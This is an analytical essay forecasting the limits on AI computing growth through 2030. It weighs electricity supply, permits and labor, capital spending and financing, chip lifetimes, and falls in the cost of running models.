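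Official forecasts cover all data centers and give annual electricity use. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, up from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, an average of 37–66 gigawatts, compared with 20 gigawatts in 2023. Patel expects data centers to use 10% of US power by 2028, within the laboratory's range of 6.7–12%.

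The chip trend is much steeper than any of these. AI capacity was about 10 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, and Patel expects another 20 that year. If chip output kept growing 2.5× a year, capacity would pass 100 gigawatts during 2028. The table shows how much power plant capacity each year's new chips would need, at 1.5 gigawatts of plants per gigawatt of chips.

| Year | New AI capacity at the current chip trend | New power plants needed |
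|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 40 GW | 60 GW |
| 2028 | 75 GW | about 110 GW |
| 2029 | 140 GW | 210 GW |
| 2030 | 270 GW | about 400 GW |

By comparison, the US Energy Information Administration counted 53 gigawatts of new generating capacity on US grids in 2025, the most in over twenty years, and developers planned 86 gigawatts for 2026. Solar panels and batteries made up most of both totals, and they provide much less round-the-clock power than their rated capacity. American grids alone could therefore fall behind the need as early as 2027. By 2029 the need would be about four times the capacity the United States added in 2025.

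This is the best argument for electricity as the limit, but it assumes that chip output keeps growing 2.5× a year through 2030. If wafers or memory slow that growth to 1.6× a year from 2028, new AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, grows only about 1.2× a year, and the power plants needed in 2030 total closer to 110 gigawatts than 400.

### Patel's reply

Patel thinks the power industry can keep up, because there are many ways to generate electricity and their supply chains are much simpler than those for chips. Only three companies, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens, make the large turbines for combined-cycle gas plants, which use waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three could make 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. If all of that capacity went to AI, it would power about 40 gigawatts of chips.

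SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-fired generators. Some convert aircraft engines into turbines. About ten make piston engines like those in trucks, and Patel expects them to have spare capacity as car production declines. The cloud company Nebius runs ship engines to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, and Patel says it can expand production quickly. Solar and wind farms can also contribute if they have enough batteries.

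Most of these machines would generate electricity at the data center, which is called behind-the-meter power. Patel expects it to make up about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade. It usually costs more than grid power, but a company that owns its generators doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Patel says each of these sources will provide tens of gigawatts, and together they will provide hundreds. Data centers have already ordered hundreds of gigawatts of such equipment, though these orders may well overstate demand, as chip orders do.

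The other large source is the existing grid. Utilities build enough plants for the hottest days of summer, and much of that capacity stands idle for the rest of the year. If batteries or rarely used gas plants covered the peak hours, data centers could use that capacity the rest of the time. Patel estimates that this would free up 20% of a grid of about a terawatt, or 200 gigawatts, but concedes that the regulation is difficult.

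A more careful Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025), estimates that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption at times of strain, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. These estimates, which leave out limits on transmission lines, suggest that Patel's 200 gigawatts is too high unless batteries cover much of the demand at those times. But a company running AI researchers would lose only about 1% of its research labor by shutting down for 1% of the year, which is well worth it if the alternative is a five-year wait.

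PJM is working on "connect and manage" rules that would let large customers connect early if they reduce their use when the grid is strained. Such flexibility needs careful control. When a transmission line failed in PJM's region in 2026, nearly 4 gigawatts of data centers switched to backup power at once. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports sharp swings in voltage and frequency, and PJM is now considering stricter connection requirements.

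### What expensive power would cost

AI companies can use inefficient generators because electricity is a small part of what computing costs. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. Patel says that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50, which implies that electricity now accounts for about 10 cents of the total. Even at ten times today's price, the cost would be

$1.30 + 10 × $0.10 = $2.30 an hour,

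still less than the $2.74 that H100s were renting for in October 2026.

The same holds for the cost of building power plants. Combined-cycle plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks AI companies could pay up to $3,500. With 1.5 gigawatts of generators per gigawatt of chips, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3 billion to a project that costs around $50 billion. A gigawatt of chips earns roughly $1 billion a month in rent, so the extra $3 billion is recovered if the more expensive generators get the chips running about three months sooner.

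High electricity prices are therefore very unlikely to stop AI companies from expanding. The companies could still run short of power, however much they are willing to pay, if developers can't get permits, workers and fuel quickly enough.

### Permits, workers, fuel and voters

Large gas generators need air-pollution permits. In Memphis, Elon Musk's AI company xAI has begun removing 69 gas turbines that lacked them while it prepares a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. Patel considers permits a manageable problem because the Trump administration has loosened the rules and developers can choose states such as Texas. However, companies that move to Texas compete with each other for workers.

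Patel is more worried about labor. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, or roughly 4,200 per gigawatt. At that rate, building 20 gigawatts at once would need 83,000 people, and building 100 gigawatts would need over 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, most of them busy with other work. Amazon is already paying to house workers in West Texas for two or three years because it can't find enough plumbers and electricians nearby.

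Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple, which would draw in new workers, including some from abroad. Companies are also moving work from the building site to factories, many of them in Asia. A factory can ship a whole row of servers with power, cooling and network cables already fitted, which leaves far fewer connections to make on site. This should considerably reduce the number of workers needed per gigawatt, but it won't shorten the work on transmission lines and substations. Labor could plausibly hold growth back for several years even if there were enough generators.

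Fuel supply would become a concern at around 100 gigawatts of chips. Sites with that many chips would draw 125 gigawatts, and if gas plants supplied all of it, they would generate about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. At 50% efficiency, they would burn gas containing 2,200 terawatt-hours of energy, a little under a fifth of current US gas production. Less efficient engines could raise that share to a quarter. Gas producers could probably increase output that much over several years, though new pipelines also need permits.

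Local opposition to data centers is growing. On November 3, 2026, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict them, in 10 states by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry on nearly every measure (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

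Losing forty towns as candidate sites may matter more than their tiny share of the country would imply, because good sites also need gas pipelines, transmission lines and workers. Developers can still look for more welcoming towns. Opposition would hurt them much more if it spread to whole states, or if regulators responded to anger about electricity bills by making data centers wait for new power plants. Developers may also lose power they have already secured if a project is delayed, because some utilities withdraw unused capacity. Amazon tracks such cases on an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk."

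### China

China has no comparable shortage of generating capacity. Its National Energy Administration reported that the country added over 500 gigawatts in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States. Most of this was solar and wind, so the gap in usable power is smaller but still very large.

This power can support AI research labor only where there are chips to use it. US export controls keep most leading AI chips and memory out of China, so Chinese power does little to relieve shortages at American companies. If Chinese chipmakers caught up, or the controls ended, electricity would be much less likely to limit the world total of AI research labor. American companies can also build data centers abroad. Patel says they are going up quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, although over 70% of AI data centers are still in the United States.

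### Data centers in orbit

Musk has proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where solar power is almost free and no town can vote against them. He doubts that companies could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth. Patel doesn't expect chips to move to space before 2030. One reason is that power is a small share of total cost, and he gives several others.

One is reliability, since about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation. Sometimes a technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in, but sometimes the part has to go back to the manufacturer. A company could test its chips on the ground first, but it would then have to take the servers apart, launch them and start them again. If this took six months, it would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year life.

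Communication is also difficult. Operators often split large models across many chips, and future models may need hundreds or thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A single satellite can't be large enough to hold that many, so satellites would need fast laser links between them. Networking already accounts for 15–20% of a cluster's cost on the ground, where the lasers are mass-produced and technicians regularly clean and replug them.

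A six-month delay would be acceptable if the alternative were waiting until the 2030s, as in Loughton. Orbital data centers would then be worth considering if launches were cheap and the satellites could communicate fast enough. But they need the same processors and memory as data centers on the ground, so they would add research labor only if chips were sitting unused on Earth for lack of power.

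### How fast powered capacity could grow

A rough estimate of the growth that electricity allows starts from about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI had tracked 10 gigawatts of chips by the start of that year, and Patel expects another 20. The table gives three possibilities for the end of 2030. Each gigawatt of chips requires 1.5 gigawatts of on-site generators, but only 1.25 gigawatts of spare grid capacity because that capacity needs no new reserve.

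| Supply added from 2027 to 2030 | AI capacity at the end of 2030 | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to reach Epoch AI and EPRI's 100 GW | 100 GW | 1.35× |
| 200 GW of on-site generators, 100 GW of spare grid capacity | about 240 GW | 1.7× |
| 300 GW of on-site generators, 200 GW of spare grid capacity | about 390 GW | 1.9× |

The last row takes Patel's "hundreds of gigawatts" to mean 300 and accepts his grid estimate. Even that falls well short of the roughly 555 gigawatts that AI capacity would reach if chip output kept growing at its current pace through 2030. The middle row seems the most likely of the three. It uses a grid figure close to the Duke estimates and allows for some trouble with labor and permits. The first row is probably too low, since AI companies have already ordered far more generating equipment than it would require. If the stock at the end of 2026 is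 40 gigawatts instead of 30, the middle estimate falls to about 1.6×.

These factors measure growth in gigawatts, and computing power would grow somewhat faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. Part of the growth comes from using the grid's idle capacity, which AI companies can do only once. If they kept adding 50 gigawatts of on-site generators a year after 2030 and nothing else, a stock of 240 gigawatts would grow by only about 14% in the following year.

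## The case that capital binds first

Companies have to pay for chips, buildings and generators before the AI researchers that run on them produce anything. Going from 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2026 to 240 at the end of 2030, the middle estimate for electricity, would cost about $10.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. Those who expect capital to bind first doubt that companies and lenders will provide that much, even if factories and utilities could deliver. The Information has already called capital the primary bottleneck, but it did so when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that rely heavily on borrowed money.

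### The labs' share of the world's computing

Josh You of Epoch AI made the argument in May 2026. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, faster than the world's stock, only because the company's share of the total has been rising.

In September Epoch AI estimated how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
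|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then running. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers or recommend videos and ads.

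In Josh You's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, so their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The world's stock is now growing more slowly, at about 2.7× a year. If the two labs still managed 4×, their share would rise from 20% at the end of 2025 to 65% at the end of 2028, and a year later they would need nearly every AI chip in the world. In practice they would run short of available chips sooner, because other companies have secured much of the supply through long contracts.

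The labs' spending suggests that they are still trying to grow at this pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Some of this money only moves existing chips from one lab to another, without adding to the world total. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

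### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the labs have no more share to gain, they can keep growing 4× a year only if the world buys four times as much computing every year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, spending has to grow by

4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1× a year.

Josh You expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To roughly triple each year from $1 trillion, it would have to reach $3.1 trillion after one year, $9.5 trillion after two and $29 trillion after three. The last figure is about a quarter of world output, which is about $120 trillion, and is roughly what the world now invests in everything, including houses and roads. Josh You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

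The capital expenditure required depends somewhat on how fast chips get cheaper. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At 49%, capital expenditure would have to reach $19 trillion after three years instead of $29 trillion, which is hardly more plausible.

The 49% is also an unreliable basis for forecasts. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The data cover chips but not buildings or networks, and they stop at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Nvidia has since told customers to expect price increases of more than 15% on Rubin and Grace Blackwell systems from the start of 2027, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), SEC-API.io's review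 of 42 companies' disclosures. When Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the cost of memory. Rubin's higher speed should offset at least part of these price increases.

Keeping the world's chip sales growing at their recent 2.5× a year would take much less money than growing them 4× a year. Capital expenditure would have to grow 92% a year if chips improve by 30% a year, or 68% if they improve by 49%. The large cloud companies have been raising it by about 70% a year, which suggests that 49% describes the last few years better, although the 30% figure is based on a longer record.

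### Who is paying now

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They have raised their full-year spending plans since January.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
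| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies have so far not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". In early November, analysts' average forecast for the four was $1.04 trillion, about 42% above 2026, according to a Jefferies bank note cited in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese ones, to rise 60%, from $957 billion to over $1.5 trillion (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

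Until recently the big companies could pay for all this from their operating cash flow, which is the cash a company's business brings in before investment. Capital expenditure took 41% of the American cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2023, and Jefferies projected in spring 2026 that it would take 92% that year (*AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026)). Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle combined was growing 70% a year while operating cash flow was growing 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

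In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. On Epoch AI's trends, Google would have reached that point in early 2027 and Meta in the second half of 2027, so both reached it earlier than expected. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall partly reflects a European fine and inventory for TPU sales. Over the past twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon alone was $42 billion short over the year, about a fifth of its planned 2026 spending.

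As a group, the four companies had only just begun to need outside money, and they will need much more in 2027. The Next Web (2026) cites a July Reuters tally in which yearly capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while operating cash flow rises by about $340 billion. Savings, borrowing and share sales would have to cover the remaining 36% of the increase in spending. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

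The companies are also leasing more of their data centers. A developer borrows the money to build, and the tenant promises years of rent, so the lease works much like debt. By mid-2026 Microsoft had signed $329 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $93 billion, and Meta had signed $279 billion.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

Someone who pays $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI capacity wants to recover the money, with a return, before the servers become useless. The rent required depends mainly on how long the servers last. The table assumes an 8% return, close to what lenders charge on Anthropic's riskier projects. It also assumes that servers and networking make up 65% of the cost, as in Google's latest quarter, that the buildings last 20 years, and that running the site costs $0.9 billion a year, as estimated in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

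| Working life of the servers | Rent needed per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $20.9 billion |
| 3 years | $15.3 billion |
| 5 years | $10.8 billion |
| 6 years | $9.7 billion |
| 8 years | $8.3 billion |

At the March 2026 rent of $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt, investors earn roughly the return they need if servers last five years and lose money if they last three. Newer contracts pay more. In the second quarter, Nebius signed at the equivalent of $20–25 billion a year per gigawatt, and its chief executive said it could have sold all of its 2027 capacity on those terms. That rent would repay investors even if the servers lasted only two or three years. Some sites also cost less to build. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a typical gigawatt, the rent needed over five years falls to $8.4 billion a year.

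### How long a chip lasts

The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips are economically useful for three years or less. Google writes off its servers over six years, and Nebius recently lengthened its write-off period to five. The choice of period greatly affects reported profits. If the four big companies put 65% of this year's spending into servers and networking, that is about $475 billion. Writing that off would cost $79 billion a year over six years, or $158 billion a year over three.

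Patel explains the reasoning for assuming that chips have a short useful life. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips and raises the price by only 50–100%. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

It actually rented for $2.74 in October 2026. Patel says H100 prices are strong because buyers can't get enough new chips and because better models get more valuable work out of old ones. CoreWeave has signed a contract that keeps a chip from 2020 in use into 2029. So far the evidence is clearly against Burry's three years, at least for chips that can run current models.

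However, this evidence comes from a shortage. If TSMC and the memory makers catch up with demand around 2028 or 2029, chips bought today will face cheap competition halfway through their expected lives, and rents could fall toward Patel's lower figures. The faster the physical limits ease, the riskier it is to buy chips at today's prices, which could make lenders cautious just as supply improves.

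### The fall in AI shares

Investors turned against AI spending in the autumn of 2026. On October 29 Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13%, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Slower growth in search partly caused the drop. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose 68% while its revenue rose 26%, so its operating income fell 37%.

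The sharpest fall came on November 5, two days after American voters rejected data centers in local ballots. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq ended about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Shares in makers of chips and networking equipment fell most, as investors feared that data center construction would end early (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Shares fell again around the world on November 20, the day after Anthropic's record stock market debut (Morningstar, 2026, *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount*). By the end of the month, the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value in two months, 24/7 Wall St. reported. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, almost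 exactly its November 5 level.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that Anthropic's shares rose on November 25 while those of infrastructure companies kept falling. These movements are compatible because companies that buy computing can gain from cheaper chips and data centers.

Companies barely changed their spending plans during the first part of the sell-off. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signaled in late October that they would keep investing (Kitson 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but it did so because other companies delivered capacity late. These plans predate November 5, and the companies normally announce new ones with their results in late January.

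Existing contracts would delay any cut in spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together, these are more than five times its 2026 capital expenditure. Because the commitments run over several years, a loss of investor confidence now would mostly affect what gets built from 2028 on.

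Credit markets may matter more than share prices, since the big companies are beginning to borrow. According to Jefferies, the extra interest that lenders charge rose noticeably this autumn. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. The smaller cloud companies are the most exposed. According to SEC-API.io's review, they had $45–50 billion in cash and credit in August but had contracted to build $165–175 billion of data centers. CoreWeave's borrowing rate had already risen from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark in five months.

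The higher interest rate alone would not make projects unprofitable. Adding the same 3.25 points to the 8% return raises the rent needed over five years from $10.8 billion to $12 billion. Shortening the servers' life to three years raises it to $15.3 billion. The greater risk to borrowers is that lenders will expect rents to collapse and refuse to lend at any rate.

Doubts about money limited how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic could get, at least for a while. By Patel's account, suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months in the second half of 2025 because they didn't think it could pay. Once it had raised more money, they were eager to sign. Anthropic chose to hold back because it feared going bankrupt if revenue fell short, and in 2026 it had to turn to lower-quality providers and pay more.

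Capital was not yet the binding limit worldwide in late 2026, since memory was sold out well in advance and rental prices for most Nvidia chips were still rising. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply.

### Borrowing against future rent

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because a lab doesn't need to have the cash itself. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion in debt financing for the program.

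Most of the debt pays for chips. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo have committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold, and it then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom accepts this risk because it earns money on every TPU.

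The rest, about $15.2 billion, pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack leases the buildings and provides them to Anthropic. If Fluidstack fails to pay its rent, Google covers part of the lenders' losses on these data centers.

These guarantees lower the interest rate on the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom protects, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, though part of the difference is because the protected lenders also get repaid first. Tenants that lenders trust less also pay higher rent. Anthropic pays about $2.37 million per megawatt a year for a powered building at one site, while Amazon pays about $1.22 million at another.

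Anthropic's debt is good evidence that a young company can finance a gigawatt or two. It is weaker evidence for tens of gigawatts, because the guarantors can back only so much debt. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would expose it to $600 billion, or about fourteen years of its AI chip sales at the spring 2026 rate. Google has begun to spend more cash than it takes in. Lenders could do without guarantees if Anthropic's own revenue grew enough, and it had passed an annual rate of $47 billion by May. Private lenders also remained willing to supply very large sums. Forkast reported that Anthropic raised $71 billion in two months.

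### If AI labor repays its cost in months

The case against a lasting capital limit is that AI workers could quickly earn back the cost of their chips. An H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, or about $61,000 in total. If it could do the work of one person who earns $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself in a little over seven months. Based on late-2025 figures for GPT-5, each H100-equivalent could do the work of at least 1.6 people on tasks within the model's ability, which would shorten the payback to less than five months.

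Investments that repay themselves this fast can finance their own growth. In the simplest case, owners spend all the revenue left from each gigawatt after running costs on more capacity, which costs $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Growth factor of capacity, with no outside money |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.2× |
| $25 billion | 1.5× |
| $46 billion | 1.9× |
| $100 billion | 3× |

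Capacity has to grow 1.9× a year in gigawatts for chip sales to keep growing 2.5× a year in computing power. AI companies could therefore do without investors if each gigawatt earned about $46 billion a year, roughly four times the rent in early 2026. At $100 billion a year, a gigawatt would pay for itself in six months, money would no longer be a limit, and companies would buy every chip that factories could make.

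Current prices don't suggest that AI is close to this point. An H100 rented at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year. If buyers could reliably use one to replace a $100,000 worker, they would bid much more for it. Patel's estimates for Anthropic support the same conclusion. He calculated that it would need about 4 gigawatts to earn another $60 billion a year. That is $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt, most of which goes to rent.

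AI research labor might also take longer to earn back its cost than AI labor in general. An AI researcher brings in no revenue until its work leads to a better model that customers buy, and competition between labs may push down the price of that model. The thousandth AI researcher on a problem is also probably worth less than the first. A lab could still buy far more research labor than its current revenue justifies, but only if its investors believe the research will eventually pay off.

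Investors can change their minds much faster than companies can build factories. If a model clearly did the work of a skilled researcher, AI companies could raise a great deal of money within months, and a shortage of chips, memory or power would then limit growth. If the evidence stayed ambiguous, a few bad quarters could cut off funding while the factories still had spare capacity.

### Computing growth at different rates of spending

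If chips keep the same share of capital expenditure, the growth in chip sales, measured in computing power, is the growth in capital expenditure times the growth in computing per dollar. The table uses this assumption and both estimates of growth in computing per dollar.

| Growth in capital expenditure per year | Computing sold, if a dollar buys 1.3× as much each year | Computing sold, if it buys 1.49× as much | Capital expenditure after three years, starting from $1 trillion |
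|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3× | 1.5× | $1 trillion |
| 20% | 1.6× | 1.8× | $1.7 trillion |
| 70% | 2.2× | 2.5× | $4.9 trillion |
| 200% | 3.9× | 4.5× | $27 trillion |

The installed stock would respond more slowly, still growing about 1.8× in the first year of flat spending.

The forecasts of 42–60% growth in spending for 2027 imply that 1.8–2.4× as much computing will be sold. Analysts expect little growth after that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their average forecast at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion each year through 2030. This nearly flat spending corresponds to the first row.

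Such forecasts have been much too low before. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Extending the 70% trend worked better. Epoch AI did this in February and projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)).

But the trend gets harder to pay for each year. If capital expenditure grew 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027, companies would spend about $10.5 trillion by the end of 2030, enough to match the middle estimate of electricity supply. If the equipment lasted five years and investors required an 8% return, it would have to bring in about $2.3 trillion a year in rent. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of a little over $70 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so AI revenue would have to grow about thirtyfold. If wages make up half of world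 output, $2.3 trillion is about 4% of what the world pays its workers. AI could earn that if it replaced or assisted a modest share of skilled work, but investors would have to commit most of the money before knowing whether it will. Unless revenue keeps multiplying, spending seems more likely to grow at a rate between 20% and 70% a year than at either extreme. That would allow computing sales to grow 1.6–2.5× a year.

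## The case that software efficiency matters more than any physical limit

Better software can get more research out of the same chips, electricity and money, so research labor could keep growing after the supply of hardware slowed. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They estimated that the AI population could grow 25× a year, based on a 10× yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability and only 2.5× yearly growth in inference hardware. On these figures, a shortage of chips would slow growth without stopping it.

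### Where the 10× comes from

The 10× figure is based partly on a single comparison. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By March 2025, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was available for about $0.04 per million tokens. The price fell 500-fold in under three years, or 8–15× a year depending on the exact dates.

Falling prices partly reflect cheaper chips, which the 2.5× for hardware already includes. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.49× as much computing each year. At that rate, the software part of the 10× would be about 6.7×, and the AI population would grow 17× a year instead of 25×.

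MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second argument for the 10× that avoids this problem. It uses a rule of thumb that doubling "effective training compute" halves the cost of running a model of given ability. Effective training compute is the computing power used in the largest training runs, multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. They estimate that the computing power grows 4.5× a year and the efficiency 3×, so effective training compute grows 13.5× a year. A developer can use this gain to train a smarter model or a smaller one that is equally good. For the population estimate, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that all of it goes into smaller models.

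But the 4.5× is hardware growth. If we multiply all three rates, research labor grows by

4.5 × 3 × 2.5 ≈ 34× a year,

or about five doublings, and hardware supplies three and a half of them. A slowdown in chip production would therefore reduce growth twice, once through the number of chips available to run AI researchers and again through the size of the training runs that make those researchers cheaper. If both kinds of hardware growth fell to 1.6× a year and algorithms kept improving 3×, research labor would grow 7.7× a year. With no hardware growth at all, it would grow 3×.

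### What happens if hardware stops growing

Their "conservative" scenario assumes that power constraints have stopped the growth of training runs by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Research effort still grows 5× a year for the next decade, because algorithms improve 2.5× a year and the hardware for running models grows 2× a year, or a thousandfold over the decade. If that hardware stopped growing entirely, research effort would grow only 2.5× a year.

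Even 2.5× a year would be fast, multiplying research effort nearly 10,000-fold in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would take roughly 1,000 times as much research effort, which they raise to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Software improvements alone would almost reach the higher figure if they continued at that rate without new hardware.

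They also describe how software could improve faster. AI researchers could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Progress would accelerate only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled software performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that one managed only a 1.5× improvement, the process would fade. They put the chance of acceleration at roughly even. In their scenario with this feedback loop, algorithmic efficiency improves 8× a year, although hardware also keeps growing.

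### Newer evidence from prices

Economists and AI researchers have since measured the fall in prices much more carefully, and their results range from about 2× to 30× a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell 13× a year overall, 16–19× for math problems and 7–10× for games such as chess. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, finds that the cost per task at a given level of ability fell even faster, by about 30× in a year.

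In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5–10× a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open models, which earn little extra profit because many companies can offer them, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a fall of about 3× a year, which Tadepalli quotes as 3.22×, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×.

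Price indexes that cover the whole market fall more slowly still. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that prices fell 71% a year, or by a factor of 3.4, after adjusting for ability, speed and other features and weighting models by use. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses over 21,000 posted prices and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

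The table removes the 1.49× for cheaper chips, except for Gundlach and colleagues, who made their own correction.

| Source | Yearly fall in price | Without cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, all levels of ability | 13× | 8.7× |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is first reached | 4.7× | 3.2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10× | about 3× |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4× | 2.3× |
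| Zhu | 2.1× | 1.4× |

### Why the figures differ so much

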